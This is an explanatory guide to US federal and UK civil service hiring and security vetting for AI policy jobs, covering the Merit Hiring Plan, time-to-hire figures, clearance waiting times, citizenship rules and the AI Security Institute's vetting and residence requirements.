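# Slow government hiring and security clearances for AI policy jobs in the United States and the United Kingdom

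## How US federal hiring works and why it takes months

The US and UK governments employ AI policy staff to test advanced models, write technical standards, draft rules, and advise ministers and legislators. Many of these staff start work months after they apply. Applicants first go through a public hiring procedure, with rules meant to keep selection open and fair, and then usually a background investigation.

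US government AI policy jobs are spread across the executive branch and Congress. The Department of Commerce includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose AI centre tests models and works on standards with industry. The centre opened as the US AI Safety Institute, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and appears as CAISSI in some coverage from October 2026. Another part of Commerce controls exports of AI chips. The Pentagon, the Departments of State and Energy, the intelligence agencies and the White House also have AI policy staff. Congress hires its own staff for members' offices and for support bodies such as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes.

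Some of these posts need a security clearance, an official decision that a person may see classified information up to a stated level. Whether a post needs one depends more on the material involved than on the job title. Someone drafting a voluntary testing standard can work largely from published research, while someone judging a foreign laboratory's progress may need intelligence reports, so two people in the same office can face very different waits. People cannot apply for a clearance themselves. The employer that wants to hire them, called the sponsor, has to request it. Jobs that don't involve classified information still require a suitability check to decide whether a person's conduct makes them fit for federal employment.

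The usual order is application, assessment, tentative offer, checks, firm offer, and first day. A tentative offer, which some agencies call a "conditional" offer, becomes binding only if the candidate passes the required checks. Once the candidate has passed the checks needed to start work, the agency makes a firm offer with a start date.

### One application, step by step

Most federal civilian jobs belong to the competitive service, in which anyone eligible may compete and the agency must rank applicants on merit. The service had about 1.2 million employees in September 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025). The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, sets the rules and runs the USAJOBS website, which lists vacancies, but agencies do their own hiring.

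The rules have changed a good deal since 29 May 2025, when OPM and the White House domestic policy staff issued the Merit Hiring Plan, a memorandum that affects nearly every step below. On 23 February 2026, OPM added details in *Supplemental Guidance on the Merit Hiring Plan* (Hinton, 2026), which gave agencies four further documents. Advice written for applicants before mid-2025 is often wrong about specific rules.

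Before a job is announced, the manager and the human resources office agree that there is a vacancy, then write or confirm a job analysis, which lists the tasks and the skills they require. Agency leadership must also approve filling the post. The official measure of hiring time includes these steps, although applicants don't see them.

Each job announcement on USAJOBS gives the duties, pay, location, closing date, required qualifications and application instructions. It also states who may apply, and many applications fail on this requirement. Agencies can restrict a vacancy to current or former federal employees, veterans or other groups. The Congressional Research Service cites a Justice Department post open only to the department's own staff. Most posts also require US citizenship. Human resources staff check eligibility before qualifications, so a strong record doesn't help an outsider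 who applies for an internal post.

Federal résumés used to run much longer than private-sector ones, but since 27 September 2025 OPM has limited those submitted through USAJOBS to two pages. The limit applies whether applicants upload a résumé, use one stored in their profile or make one with the site's builder. OPM had agencies close every open announcement by 26 September so that everyone applying for a given job would face the same rule. Two pages leave little room for the evidence reviewers look for on each required qualification, and a general account of a career in AI research may leave out the specialised duty that the notice asks for.

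**The essay questions.** The Merit Hiring Plan added four short essays to job notices at grade GS-5 and above on the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale. They covered commitment to the Constitution, government efficiency, work ethic and, most contentiously, how the applicant would advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that applicants also had to confirm they wrote the answers without AI tools. In clarified guidance dated 28 April 2026, OPM required agencies to ask the questions for most posts from GS-5 to GS-15, but barred them from rejecting anyone who left the answers blank.

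Three public-sector unions sued over the executive-orders question, which had appeared in more than 70,000 postings by the time Judge George O'Toole blocked agencies from asking it on 11 September 2026. *Judge halts ‘favorite EO’ question on federal job applications* (Wagner, 2026) reported that the judge found no power to stop agencies from considering answers already given. The order holds while the case proceeds, according to *Court Blocks Trump-Vance Administration’s Unlawful Loyalty Question for Federal Job Applicants* (Santizo, 2026), a statement from Protect Democracy, one of the organisations representing the unions. Two weeks later OPM issued a replacement question, which *Following court order, OPM replaces “favorite EO” question for jobseekers* (Wagner, 2026) described as less about personal politics and more about the ability to follow instructions. Applicants in late 2026 should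 therefore still expect essay questions. The April rule makes answering optional, but under OPM's February guidance the answers go into the file that senior officials read before approving a selection, so they are worth writing with some care.

**The questionnaire and the skills assessment.** For years many agencies ranked applicants by a questionnaire in which people rated their own expertise, often on a five-point scale, which rewarded those who rated themselves generously. The Merit Hiring Plan ended the practice, and OPM's *Guidance on the Use of Self-Reported Assessments* (2026) directs agencies towards tests of skill. Agencies may still use a questionnaire to screen for eligibility and minimum qualifications, and can reject applicants whose résumés don't support their answers. To rank applicants, agencies must now use at least one technical or alternative assessment, such as a work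 sample, a structured interview, a writing exercise or a standard online test. Applicants can drop out of the process by missing an assessment deadline. The assessment can also add time, because an agency without a suitable test for an unusual AI post has to design or borrow one.

Human resources staff send the hiring manager a list of eligible candidates, called a certificate. A final rule of September 2025 changed how they build this list. Under the "rule of many", an agency ranks applicants numerically and sets a cut-off, which may be a passing score, a fixed number of people or a percentage of those eligible. Veterans' preference, a legal advantage for many former service members, also affects who can be chosen. An applicant may therefore meet every stated requirement and still not be on the list the manager receives.

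**Interview and selection.** Agencies decide how many people to interview and how many rounds to hold. OPM's *Guidance on Agency Leadership Involvement in Implementing the Merit Hiring Plan* (2026) no longer leaves the final choice to the manager. A strategic hiring committee of senior officials or their designees reviews the preferred candidate's résumé, essay answers and interview notes, and must approve the selection before the agency makes a tentative offer. Agency leaders or their designees should also hold a final "executive interview". Both steps depend on when busy people are available, so a candidate whose interviews went well may hear nothing for weeks.

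**Tentative offer, checks and firm offer.** Once the committee agrees, human resources staff make the tentative offer and start the checks. These may be fairly light for a post with no access to classified information. A post that needs a clearance also requires an investigation, and its length depends on the clearance level and the candidate's history. The agency can withdraw the offer after either kind of check, so it is risky to resign from another job on the basis of a tentative offer.

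### Shared lists of candidates

The May 2025 plan also pushed agencies to stop running a separate competition for every vacancy. When several agencies need similar people, one of them, or OPM, can advertise once, assess the applicants and share the resulting list of candidates, called a certificate. Any participating agency can then select from it without a new announcement. Managers are now expected to check existing shared lists before opening their own competition.

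*Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* (Kupor, 2026), a memorandum from OPM's director, reports that by June 2026 there were 3,529 qualified candidates on the lists from OPM's cross-government hiring, 1,829 of them in technology. These candidates had passed the assessment but still needed an agency to select them. For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, OPM wants at least 60% of new external hires in the competitive service to come from such lists, known as shared certificates. If agencies get near that figure, a growing share of openings will never be advertised separately, and candidates will have to apply to a pool to be considered for them. US Tech Force, a federal recruitment programme for technologists, works this way.

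### What the time-to-hire figures count

The federal government took an average of 101 days to hire someone in fiscal 2024, according to OPM data cited by MeriTalk, and the Merit Hiring Plan set a target of under 80 days. In late August 2026, OPM's chief information officer, Starr, wrote in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* that the average was now 87 days and confirmed that the target stands. That would be two weeks faster, although Starr did not say what period the new average covers.

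OPM's model for the 80-day target counts from the day a manager confirms the need to fill a post to the new employee's first day, so some of the time passes before the notice appears on USAJOBS. An applicant's wait starts later, but the average time to hire is still a poor forecast of it. The average covers only completed hires, so it leaves out a search that the agency abandons after four months. Official counts can also include internal promotions, and people who already work for the agency usually need fewer new checks than outsiders. Go Government's *Federal Application Process*, a guide for jobseekers, gives a more useful range for someone planning a move, which is two to six months, sometimes longer, from application to first day.

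Agencies can easily miscalculate time to hire, as an inspector general's review of GAO's own hiring shows. GAO OIG's *Time to Hire* (August 2026) examined 66 hires that GAO completed in fiscal 2024 in contracting, human resources and information technology. GAO's internal calculation left out 20 of them, 16 because staff had never entered the actual start date in the database and four for reasons staff could not definitely explain. Staff also recorded the wrong date for the start of the hiring process. It begins when human resources staff consult the hiring manager about a vacancy, but they recorded the day the consultation ended, and consultations often took longer than the two days allotted.

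After adding back the missing hires, the inspector general calculated an average of about 103 days, compared with an internal target of 98 or 101 days, depending on who ranks the applicants. The true average may be higher because the data still included the late start dates. GAO had used a looser target of 107 or 111 days in reports to its own management.

GAO's 66 hires are a reason to be cautious about small differences between agencies, but they can't be used to correct the government-wide average, because they come from a single agency that belongs to the legislative branch and doesn't have to follow OPM's rules. In information technology, the closest of the three fields to technical AI work, GAO took 105.4 days, while the executive branch agencies on OPM's public dashboard averaged 94.6. Some of that gap may come from record-keeping, since the inspector general did not verify the dashboard's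 data.

### Excepted service and direct hire

Two kinds of special authority let agencies bypass the standard hiring process. The first covers excepted-service posts, which are exempt from the competitive rules. Agencies fill them under their own procedures or under one of several "schedules" for particular purposes. The intelligence agencies hire this way, as do many fellowship and temporary programmes. The second, direct-hire authority, applies within the competitive service. Where OPM finds a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need, an agency may appoint a qualified applicant without ranking candidates or applying veterans' preference.

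At the end of December 2023, OPM authorised direct hire for certain AI-related occupations across government, along with temporary excepted appointments under Schedule A, according to Government Executive's *OPM authorizes hiring flexibilities for AI* (2024). These authorisations supported an AI hiring drive under the previous administration, and their terms may no longer apply in late 2026. Applicants can check which hiring authority the job announcement names.

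Direct hire saves time, but less than its name suggests, because it removes little besides the ranking stage. The agency still has to approve the vacancy, interview candidates, and run its checks, and OPM now also expects a validated assessment. The Internal Revenue Service hired about 31,000 people in fiscal 2023, partly through direct hire, yet more than a third of the hires took longer than 80 days, according to FEDweek's *‘Aging Systems,’ Other Problems Hampering IRS Hiring Surge, Audit Says*. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) traced the delays to the causes named in the title of its 2024 audit, *Communication Breakdowns, Hiring Volume Surges, and Aging System Integration Challenges Delayed Some*, and direct hire can't fix any of them. The IRS was hiring in bulk, which an AI policy office seldom does, but the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation,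 concluded in November 2025 that even expedited routes for hiring AI talent often take three to six months.

Schedule Policy/Career, a newer excepted category, affects job security more than hiring speed. Under a rule in force since 9 March 2026, agencies may move career posts that influence policy into this schedule. OPM describes these as non-partisan career positions, but the people in them serve at will and lose the usual procedures and appeals against dismissal. AI policy posts could plausibly be included, so it is worth asking about the schedule before accepting an offer.

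### Freezes, staffing limits and shutdowns

Some delays come from presidential orders rather than from the applicant or the hiring procedure. On 20 January 2025 President Trump froze federal civilian hiring, with exceptions that included national security and public safety, and later extended the freeze to 15 October 2025. A separate order in February 2025 called for a plan under which agencies would hire no more than one person for every four who left.

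Executive Order 14356, signed the day the last extension ran out, put standing controls in place. It requires the hiring committees already described and an annual staffing plan for each agency. These limits are in force in late 2026. *Guidance on Annual Staffing Plans* (Kupor, 2026) gave agencies until 30 September to submit their plans for fiscal 2027. Their committees must keep all hiring during the year consistent with those plans. If a manager wanted an AI specialist in February and the plan had no place for one, the agency would have to amend the plan in coordination with OPM and the White House budget office.

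The staffing controls both help and hinder hiring for AI posts. Under the same guidance, agencies are to reserve positions and payroll for technology staff, including AI specialists, and to place new jobs outside the Washington area where the mission permits. Positions related to national security are exempt from the order. Jobs exempt from the staffing limits therefore often require a clearance, so an applicant may save time at the approval stage but lose it during the clearance investigation.

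Government shutdowns can also delay hiring. When Congress fails to fund an agency, the agency must send home staff whose work isn't legally excepted, and these may include the people who process applications. Vacancy notices can still appear during a shutdown, so a new notice is weak evidence that anyone is reading applications. During the autumn 2025 shutdown, about 1,700 job posts had gone up by 7 November, according to King (2025), in *Lawsuit targets Trump’s political loyalty test for federal hires*. A shutdown can begin on 1 October each year, when the new fiscal year starts, or whenever a temporary funding law expires.

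## US security clearances: stages, waiting times and citizenship

After making a tentative offer, the agency starts checking the candidate, a process the government calls personnel vetting. How long this takes depends on the clearance level, the candidate's history and the number of cases already waiting.

### Suitability, public trust and clearance levels

The basic check for most civil-service jobs is suitability, which covers conduct such as dishonesty, crime, misconduct in earlier jobs, and drug or alcohol misuse. Excepted-service staff and contractors go through a very similar check called fitness, as Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues explain in the research organisation RAND's *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (2026). Agencies label some posts "public trust". These posts don't involve handling classified information, but poor judgement or misconduct in them could damage government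 operations or public confidence.

A security clearance covers only classified information, and its three levels reflect the harm a leak could do. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023), disclosure would cause "damage" to national security at the Confidential level, "serious damage" at Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" at Top Secret. Information about intelligence sources and methods usually requires a Top Secret clearance plus further approval, under stricter standards, for sensitive compartmented information (SCI). Job notices often write the combination as TS/SCI. Clearance holders can read only the material at their level that they need for their work, and they must first sign a nondisclosure agreement.

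Official statistics mostly group posts by risk. The moderate-risk tier covers Secret clearances and some public trust posts, and the high-risk tier covers Top Secret, SCI and the more sensitive public trust posts, according to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025). A job with no classified work can therefore require an investigation at the same tier as a Top Secret job.

### Initiation, investigation and adjudication

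The sponsor first decides that the post needs access to classified information, then asks the candidate to complete a questionnaire, usually Standard Form 86. The form covers homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and travel, finances, drug use and police records. Most candidates also give fingerprints. The agency's security office reviews the package and sends it to the investigators. A simpler form, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, began rolling out in April 2026, starting with five-year updates from people already in the system, so new candidates should still expect Standard Form 86.

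The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, carries out about 95% of federal background investigations. The CIA, the FBI, the State Department and the National Security Agency can run their own. Investigators compare the form with official records and other sources, and often interview the candidate. They may follow up with more questions, but they don't decide whether to grant the clearance.

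An adjudicator, generally in the sponsoring agency, decides whether to grant the clearance by applying 13 published guidelines, which include foreign influence, finances, drug involvement and personal conduct. Adjudicators weigh a person's whole history, including how serious a problem was, how long ago it happened and what has changed since. Candidates can appeal against a refusal within the agency, but courts generally don't review the decision. After approval, automated record checks continue for as long as the person stays in the job.

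### How long it takes

Contractors, the employees of companies that work for the government, have the longest current average waits. ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for people with clearances, reported DCSA's figures for 2026. A Top Secret clearance took an average of 243 days (20 for initiation, 97 for investigation and 126 for adjudication), and a Secret clearance took 197 (21, 59 and 117). A Top Secret candidate may therefore wait about four months for a decision after the investigation ends.

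Government-wide averages are much shorter. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, the senior officials who oversee vetting reform, gives averages of 148 days for high-risk posts and 85 for moderate-risk ones in the second quarter of fiscal 2026 (January to March), against targets of 75 and 40 days. The high-risk figure is still a sharp improvement. A year earlier, initial Top Secret clearances took an average of 206 days, after several years of generally rising waits, according to *Personnel Vetting*, GAO's February testimony to Congress (Czyz, 2026).

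| Who and what the average covers | Cases counted | Top Secret or high risk | Secret or moderate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors, whole process, 2026 (ClearanceJobs) | All | 243 days | 197 days |
| Government-wide national security posts, whole process, January to March 2026 (Performance Accountability Council) | Fastest 90% | 148 days | 85 days |
| DCSA investigations alone, April to June 2026 (Performance Accountability Council) | All | 82 days | 57 days |
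| Preliminary determinations, April to June 2026 (Performance Accountability Council) | Agencies that reported | 24 days | 11 days |

Contractor averages are higher than government-wide averages partly because the government-wide data, as ClearanceJobs has pointed out, include a very large number of military recruits, who pull the average down. The first quarter of fiscal 2026 allows a fairer comparison because both sets of figures counted only the fastest 90% of cases. Contractors averaged 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret that quarter, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). The government-wide averages were 205 and 92 days, which were 22 days shorter for Top Secret and 64 days shorter for Secret.

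The rest of the difference comes from timing and a change in counting. The "fastest 90%" method, which Congress set in 2004, left the slowest tenth of cases out of the published averages. In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, the council began counting every case. DCSA's high-risk investigations averaged 82 days that quarter under the new method and would have averaged 67 under the old one. The contractor figures of 243 and 197 days also count every case, so at least part of the rise from 227 and 156 days comes from the change in counting.

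For civilians applying for AI policy posts, the contractor averages are a safer basis for planning than those for military recruits, because ClearanceJobs expects processing times for the Pentagon's civilian staff to be fairly close to those for contractors. DCSA doesn't publish the spread of waiting times around these averages. A simple case might finish in 90 days, while one with foreign ties or unpaid debts might take 300.

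Older figures need more caution. GAO checked 305 statistics from seven agencies for the third quarter of fiscal 2024 and found 63% of them inaccurate or incomplete. Of the 42 that measured timeliness, 36 were wrong, 30 of them because of one mistake by DCSA. It removed the slowest 10% of cases separately for each stage, so each average left out that stage's longest delays. It should have removed the slowest 10% once, by total time, and used the remaining cases for every average. At the General Services Administration, for example, the mistake made the average initiation time appear to be 28 days instead of 36.

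GAO chose the seven agencies for variety, so the 63% figure can't be generalized to the whole government. But DCSA's mistake affected the timing data for 95% of clearances. As a result, much of the timing data the government published from 2020 to 2024 made the process look faster than it was. The older data also left out up to 15 days that candidates spent filling in and correcting the form. DCSA corrected its method from fiscal 2025, but GAO wrote in 2026 that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees clearances, had still not dealt with the reliability of its data.

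Waiting times could lengthen again because the number of cases pending at DCSA grew in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, after shrinking for more than a year. The council expects this to slow investigations. DCSA hopes software will help. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency is trying to have AI make very small decisions and pass them to a person. The average contractor case still takes more than six months, so applicants can't count on getting a clearance in hours.

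### Starting work before the investigation ends

About 80% of people going through vetting don't have to wait for a final decision before starting work, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). They start after a preliminary determination, in which the agency reviews the form, fingerprints and a few of the most informative record checks, and accepts some risk while the full investigation continues. Preliminary determinations took an average of 24 days for high-risk posts and 11 days for moderate-risk posts in the third quarter of fiscal 2026.

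Both figures are rough. Only about half of agencies supplied data in the previous quarter, and those that report don't all measure the time the same way. The 80% covers everyone in vetting, including people in low-risk jobs with no classified work, so it isn't the chance that a Top Secret candidate can start early.

A preliminary determination lets someone begin work but doesn't give access to classified information. An interim clearance gives temporary access to some of it while the investigation continues. An AI specialist might therefore start work after a preliminary determination, spend some months on published research and unclassified drafts, and join classified meetings only after receiving an interim or final clearance. DCSA doesn't publish the share of contractors who get interim clearances or how long they wait, so applicants can't estimate their odds. The sponsor's security office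 may know what usually happens for similar posts.

Starting before vetting is complete is harder in intelligence jobs. A new analyst may have almost nothing useful to do without classified material, and uncleared staff often can't work in the building. The head of the intelligence agency or a designee must also approve temporary access to SCI. Some intelligence posts require a polygraph, a medical examination or a psychological evaluation, which most federal vetting doesn't include.

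Long waits also occur outside the intelligence agencies. In September 2026, about 250 people selected for jobs at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, were waiting for clearances, according to its acting director, Nick Andersen (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). The agency had lost about a third of its staff, and in June the department had promised to refill about 600 jobs, so the number waiting was equal to roughly two-fifths of the posts it wanted to fill. Smalley described these people as already hired, but the headline of DiMolfetta (2026) was *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*. It is safer for a candidate in that position to assume they are only a prospective hire until a firm offer arrives.

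### Preparing the forms

Candidates can collect the information before anyone asks for it. Useful records include:

- past addresses and jobs, with dates and the names of people who can confirm them
- trips abroad, with dates and purposes
- foreign relatives, friends and close colleagues, with citizenship and how often the candidate is in touch
- loans, overdue accounts, unpaid taxes and any property or business interests abroad
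- past drug use, arrests and charges, with approximate dates

The section on foreign contacts is likely to take AI researchers the longest, because many have studied or worked with people from other countries. Candidates need to list only foreign nationals with whom they have had close or continuing contact within a set period, and to whom they or their partner are bound by affection, influence, common interests or obligation. A co-author who has become a friend may well count, but someone met once at a conference probably doesn't. Naturalised Americans and people with both US and foreign citizenship aren't foreign nationals for this purpose. Walsh and colleagues advise candidates to give the details they already have and explain any gaps in the comment box. In most cases, candidates should not contact the person to get the missing details.

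Candidates should complete every question in their own words, without AI tools, and ask the security office about anything unclear, because mistakes cause delays. When investigators reject a case, resolving the problem takes an average of 12.5 days, according to the Performance Accountability Council. They rejected 2.9% of cases in the third quarter of fiscal 2026. Candidates have some control over common causes such as incomplete forms and missing fingerprints, but not over others, such as an agency requesting the wrong level of investigation. Agencies also catch errors before they send a form on. Officials at the US Agency for International Development told GAO that they found mistakes in half of all applications, compared with 5% at DCSA.

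After submitting the form, candidates can help by replying quickly to interview requests and reporting any change of phone number or address. DCSA has also launched an online platform where candidates can track their case.

### What does and does not disqualify a candidate

Many people rule themselves out, or hide past problems, because they misunderstand the standards. Most past problems don't lead to automatic refusal, and leaving them off the form can do more harm than the problems themselves. Someone who has already submitted a wrong answer should tell the security officer at once and explain it in the interview.

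Candidates are most likely to get bad advice about drug use. Cannabis remains illegal under federal law, so candidates must report using it even if they did so legally under state law or on a doctor's recommendation. Past use isn't automatically disqualifying. Adjudicators consider how often and how recently the person used it, and whether they intend to use it again. Current use is generally incompatible with a clearance. Even cannabidiol (CBD) products carry some risk, because many aren't federally regulated and may contain THC, the active ingredient in cannabis, which could show up on a drug test.

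Debt and mental health usually matter less than candidates fear. Student loans and mortgages paid on time generally aren't a concern, nor is a single overdue bill. Adjudicators look for debts that a person has ignored or that might leave them open to pressure. Seeking treatment for a mental health problem doesn't harm a candidate's chances, according to Walsh and colleagues, and investigators have no general right to read medical records. An arrest or conviction doesn't always prevent a clearance, but some serious convictions do unless the agency grants a waiver.

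Adjudicators consider whether a particular relationship or financial interest could give a foreign government influence over the candidate. Visiting a particular country or having family there does not automatically disqualify anyone. A partner's conduct can matter too, especially shared debts or illegal drug use at home.

### Citizenship

Federal jobs and security clearances have separate citizenship rules. Executive Order 11935, signed in 1976, limits the competitive service to US citizens and non-citizen nationals, a small group mainly from American Samoa. If an agency can't find a qualified citizen, it may appoint a non-citizen with OPM's approval, but only to an excepted appointment, which doesn't give competitive status.

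That order does not cover excepted-service posts, but immigration law still applies to them. Congress has also long used annual spending laws to stop agencies paying most non-citizens who work in the continental United States. The exceptions have included permanent residents seeking citizenship, and some refugees and people with asylum who intend to become citizens. Congress can change these exceptions each year, so permanent residents may want to ask the agency's human resources office before applying. Agencies can set stricter rules, and the intelligence agencies require citizenship. Some AI policy jobs outside federal agencies are open to non-citizens.

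The rule for clearances is stricter. Under Executive Order 12968, only US citizens can normally hold one. An agency may give a non-citizen limited access, often through a limited access authorisation, if there are compelling reasons, the person has special expertise and investigators can properly check the person's previous ten years. The access covers a specific project or contract and excludes information that the United States wouldn't release to the person's own country. This might help an agency that needs a particular foreign scientist, but it isn't a realistic route into an ordinary AI policy post.

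Dual citizens can hold clearances. Under the government-wide guidelines, a second citizenship isn't disqualifying in itself, whichever country it is, and nobody has to give it up or surrender a foreign passport. Advice to destroy a passport dates from before 2017, when the Pentagon and some other agencies had such rules. Adjudicators can still examine a candidate's ties to the other country, and a willingness to renounce the citizenship may help if they doubt the person's loyalties. Individual agencies may also set extra requirements, so dual citizens may want to ask about these before relying on a particular job.

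### Moving a clearance to another agency

Someone who already has a clearance can often avoid most of the wait. A 2004 law requires agencies, with some exceptions, to accept investigations and clearance decisions that another authorised agency has completed, a practice known as reciprocity. The new employer still has to sponsor the person for a post that needs access to classified information, and may require more vetting if the post needs a higher clearance or a polygraph.

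Within the Pentagon, DCSA took an average of two days to approve clearance transfers at the same or a lower level in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, slightly longer than before, according to the Performance Accountability Council. There is no reliable average for transfers between other departments, partly because of poor records. In a 2024 survey, 22 of 31 agencies named poor or incomplete data in government IT systems as their main difficulty in accepting one another's clearances, MeriTalk reported. An unresolved alert from the automated record checks can also stop a transfer, and contractors complained to DCSA in 2026 that they had no clear timetable for resolving these alerts.

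When someone leaves a cleared job, their clearance may become inactive, but they remain eligible for a set period, during which a new sponsor may be able to restore access without starting again. Under the current reforms, anyone away from government for more than five years goes through initial vetting again. A future employer will need the clearance level, the date of the last investigation and how long eligibility will last, so it helps to get these details from the security office before leaving.

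## UK vetting and nationality rules at the AI Security Institute and the intelligence agencies

UK government hiring follows much the same order as US hiring, but the UK is more open to foreigners. The government reserves relatively few posts for UK nationals, according to UK Security Vetting's *Vetting explained* (last updated October 2025). The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is one of the employers that recruit abroad. It tests advanced AI models, some before release.

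### How AISI selects people

Applicants for technical jobs send AISI a CV and a short written statement. They then take one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test, and have two to four interviews, including one with AISI's leaders. Applicants for non-technical jobs send a CV and have the same number of interviews, sometimes with a presentation or a take-home task. According to AISI's *Careers* page, they don't have to answer in the STAR format (situation, task, action, result) that many civil service candidates rehearse.

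Hiring stages vary by job. The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* advert, which closed on 30 August 2026, listed six: a CV with a cover note of up to 500 words, a screening interview, a take-home work test, a technical interview about that test, a behavioural interview, and half an hour with a senior leader. AISI reviewed applications as they arrived, so it was better to apply early. The same team also accepts expressions of interest from engineers and security specialists who can't find a suitable vacancy.

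### What each check covers

The department responsible for a post decides which level of check the post needs. Everyone with access to government assets, including contractors and temporary staff, must meet the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS). The employer runs this check after the candidate accepts a provisional offer and can't make a firm offer until the candidate passes. The check covers identity, the right to work in the UK, at least three years of employment history, and unspent convictions, which a person must still disclose by law. Under the June 2024 standard (UK government, 2024), BPSS gives access to OFFICIAL information, the classification for most government material, and can allow supervised access to SECRET material in exceptional cases.

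BPSS isn't a security clearance. The three main clearance levels come under national security vetting, most of which is done by UK Security Vetting (UKSV), part of the Cabinet Office. As in the US, candidates need a sponsor, usually a human resources officer or a company's security controller. The sponsor opens the application, and the candidate receives a link to a security questionnaire.

The UK government's *National security vetting* guidance sets out what each level adds:

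- A Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) adds the questionnaire, spent convictions, and a search of records held by MI5, the domestic security service. It is for people who work close to public figures at risk of attack, handle information useful to terrorists, or enter certain sensitive sites unescorted.
- A Security Check (SC) adds a credit and financial history check. It allows regular, unsupervised access to SECRET material and occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET. Most candidates have no interview unless a concern remains unresolved.
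- Developed Vetting (DV) adds a full review of personal finances, a long interview, and further enquiries that include interviews with referees. It allows regular, unsupervised access to TOP SECRET material, and people also need it for any access to TOP SECRET codeword material, which has extra restrictions on who may see it.

DV interviews usually last about three hours, and most take place by video call. *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, the applicant guidance from UK Security Vetting (UKSV), lists family and relationships, money, past drug use, general political views, foreign travel and hobbies among the main themes. The UK government's *DV* guidance pack adds health, alcohol, sexual history and internet use. The officer looks for anything that could leave the candidate open to bribery or blackmail. Candidates may need to supply three months of bank and card statements, with details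 of any loans, mortgage and savings, and sending these late is likely to delay the decision. UKSV advises candidates to be completely honest, because most things that embarrass people have little bearing on security, while those who lie can lose their clearance even years later.

### Right to work, nationality and residence

Foreign applicants face three separate tests. Every UK employer has to check that they have the right to work under immigration law. The civil service nationality rules further restrict who can become a civil servant, but Commonwealth citizens, people with indefinite leave to remain (permanent residence) or EU settled status, and some others meet them. Vetting also requires applicants to have lived in the UK long enough for investigators to have a record to check. A foreigner who has lived in Leeds for ten years may therefore meet the residence test more easily than a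 British citizen who has spent those years in California.

AISI says it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, but people in non-technical jobs must meet the civil service nationality rules. AISI doesn't explain on its careers page how the technical exception works. The nationality rules apply only to civil servants, and AISI also takes people on secondments and consulting contracts, so a foreign candidate may want to ask what kind of contract is on offer. A job title may not show whether the job counts as technical. The programme manager post didn't require a machine learning researcher, but the salary included a technical allowance, which AISI describes as a feature of its technical adverts.

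Suppose a Brazilian software engineer moved to London eight months ago and applies for a technical job at AISI. The engineer's short residence in the UK may be an obstacle, though nationality and the visa are unlikely to be. Because the engineer has spent more than six months of the past three years abroad, the employer must ask for further evidence for BPSS, such as references from overseas employers or a foreign police certificate. The employer can still decide to accept the risk if some checks are incomplete. But eight months is well short of the usual residence for CTC or SC, so the engineer is mainly limited to posts that need only BPSS.

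A Brazilian policy analyst who arrived at the same time would have to meet the civil service nationality rules, even with a partner's visa that allows any job. Brazil isn't in the Commonwealth, so however flexible AISI is about vetting, it can't offer the analyst a non-technical civil service job unless one of the other criteria applies. An Indian analyst would meet the nationality rules immediately, as a Commonwealth citizen, but might not have the right to work. AISI mentions visa sponsorship only for technical jobs, so this analyst would probably need a visa from another source. If the post required vetting, either analyst might not have lived in the UK long enough to qualify.

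### Two years of residence or five?

AISI gives two different UK residence requirements for SC. Its careers page says that CTC and SC usually require at least two years of recent UK residence, and DV at least ten. But the programme manager advert and AISI's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* advert, which closed in July 2026, say that applicants for posts needing SC should "normally" have lived in the UK for the past five years. Both adverts refer applicants to the government's guidance on clearance levels, but that guidance sets no minimum number of years for any level.

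Residence figures can differ because they describe usual practice, not a legal minimum. Under the Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018), candidates need to have lived in the UK long enough for the checks to give the required level of assurance. That may mean three to ten years, depending on the level, but a lack of UK residence is "not necessarily a bar". Decision-makers consider which checks are possible and what information they have. *5 common reasons for a security clearance refusal in the UK*, from the recruitment site Security Cleared Jobs, gives similar figures and notes that applicants who fall short have to provide more verifiable information about their time abroad.

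| Who gives the figure | CTC | SC | DV |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI careers page | 2 years or more | 2 years or more | 10 years or more |
| AISI adverts, July and August 2026 | Not stated | 5 years | Not stated |
| Security Cleared Jobs | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| Cabinet Office policy, 2018 | 3 to 10 years, depending on level | 3 to 10 years, depending on level | 3 to 10 years, depending on level |

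Five years of UK residence is therefore the safer assumption for SC, and the advert for a particular job is a better guide than the general careers page. AISI's two-year figure is below the Cabinet Office's range, so it isn't a guarantee. Someone with three years in the UK and good records from their previous country still has reason to ask AISI whether it would sponsor them, though someone who arrived six months ago has much less chance.

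### How requirements differ between jobs

Some AISI posts don't require vetting beyond BPSS. AISI's *Expression of Interest* for its cyber team requires BPSS and states a strong preference for people eligible for CTC, with higher levels needed only for some roles. The programme manager and security engineer adverts contain the same standard paragraph, but a separate section makes appointment conditional on SC, which an applicant who read only the standard paragraph could easily miss.

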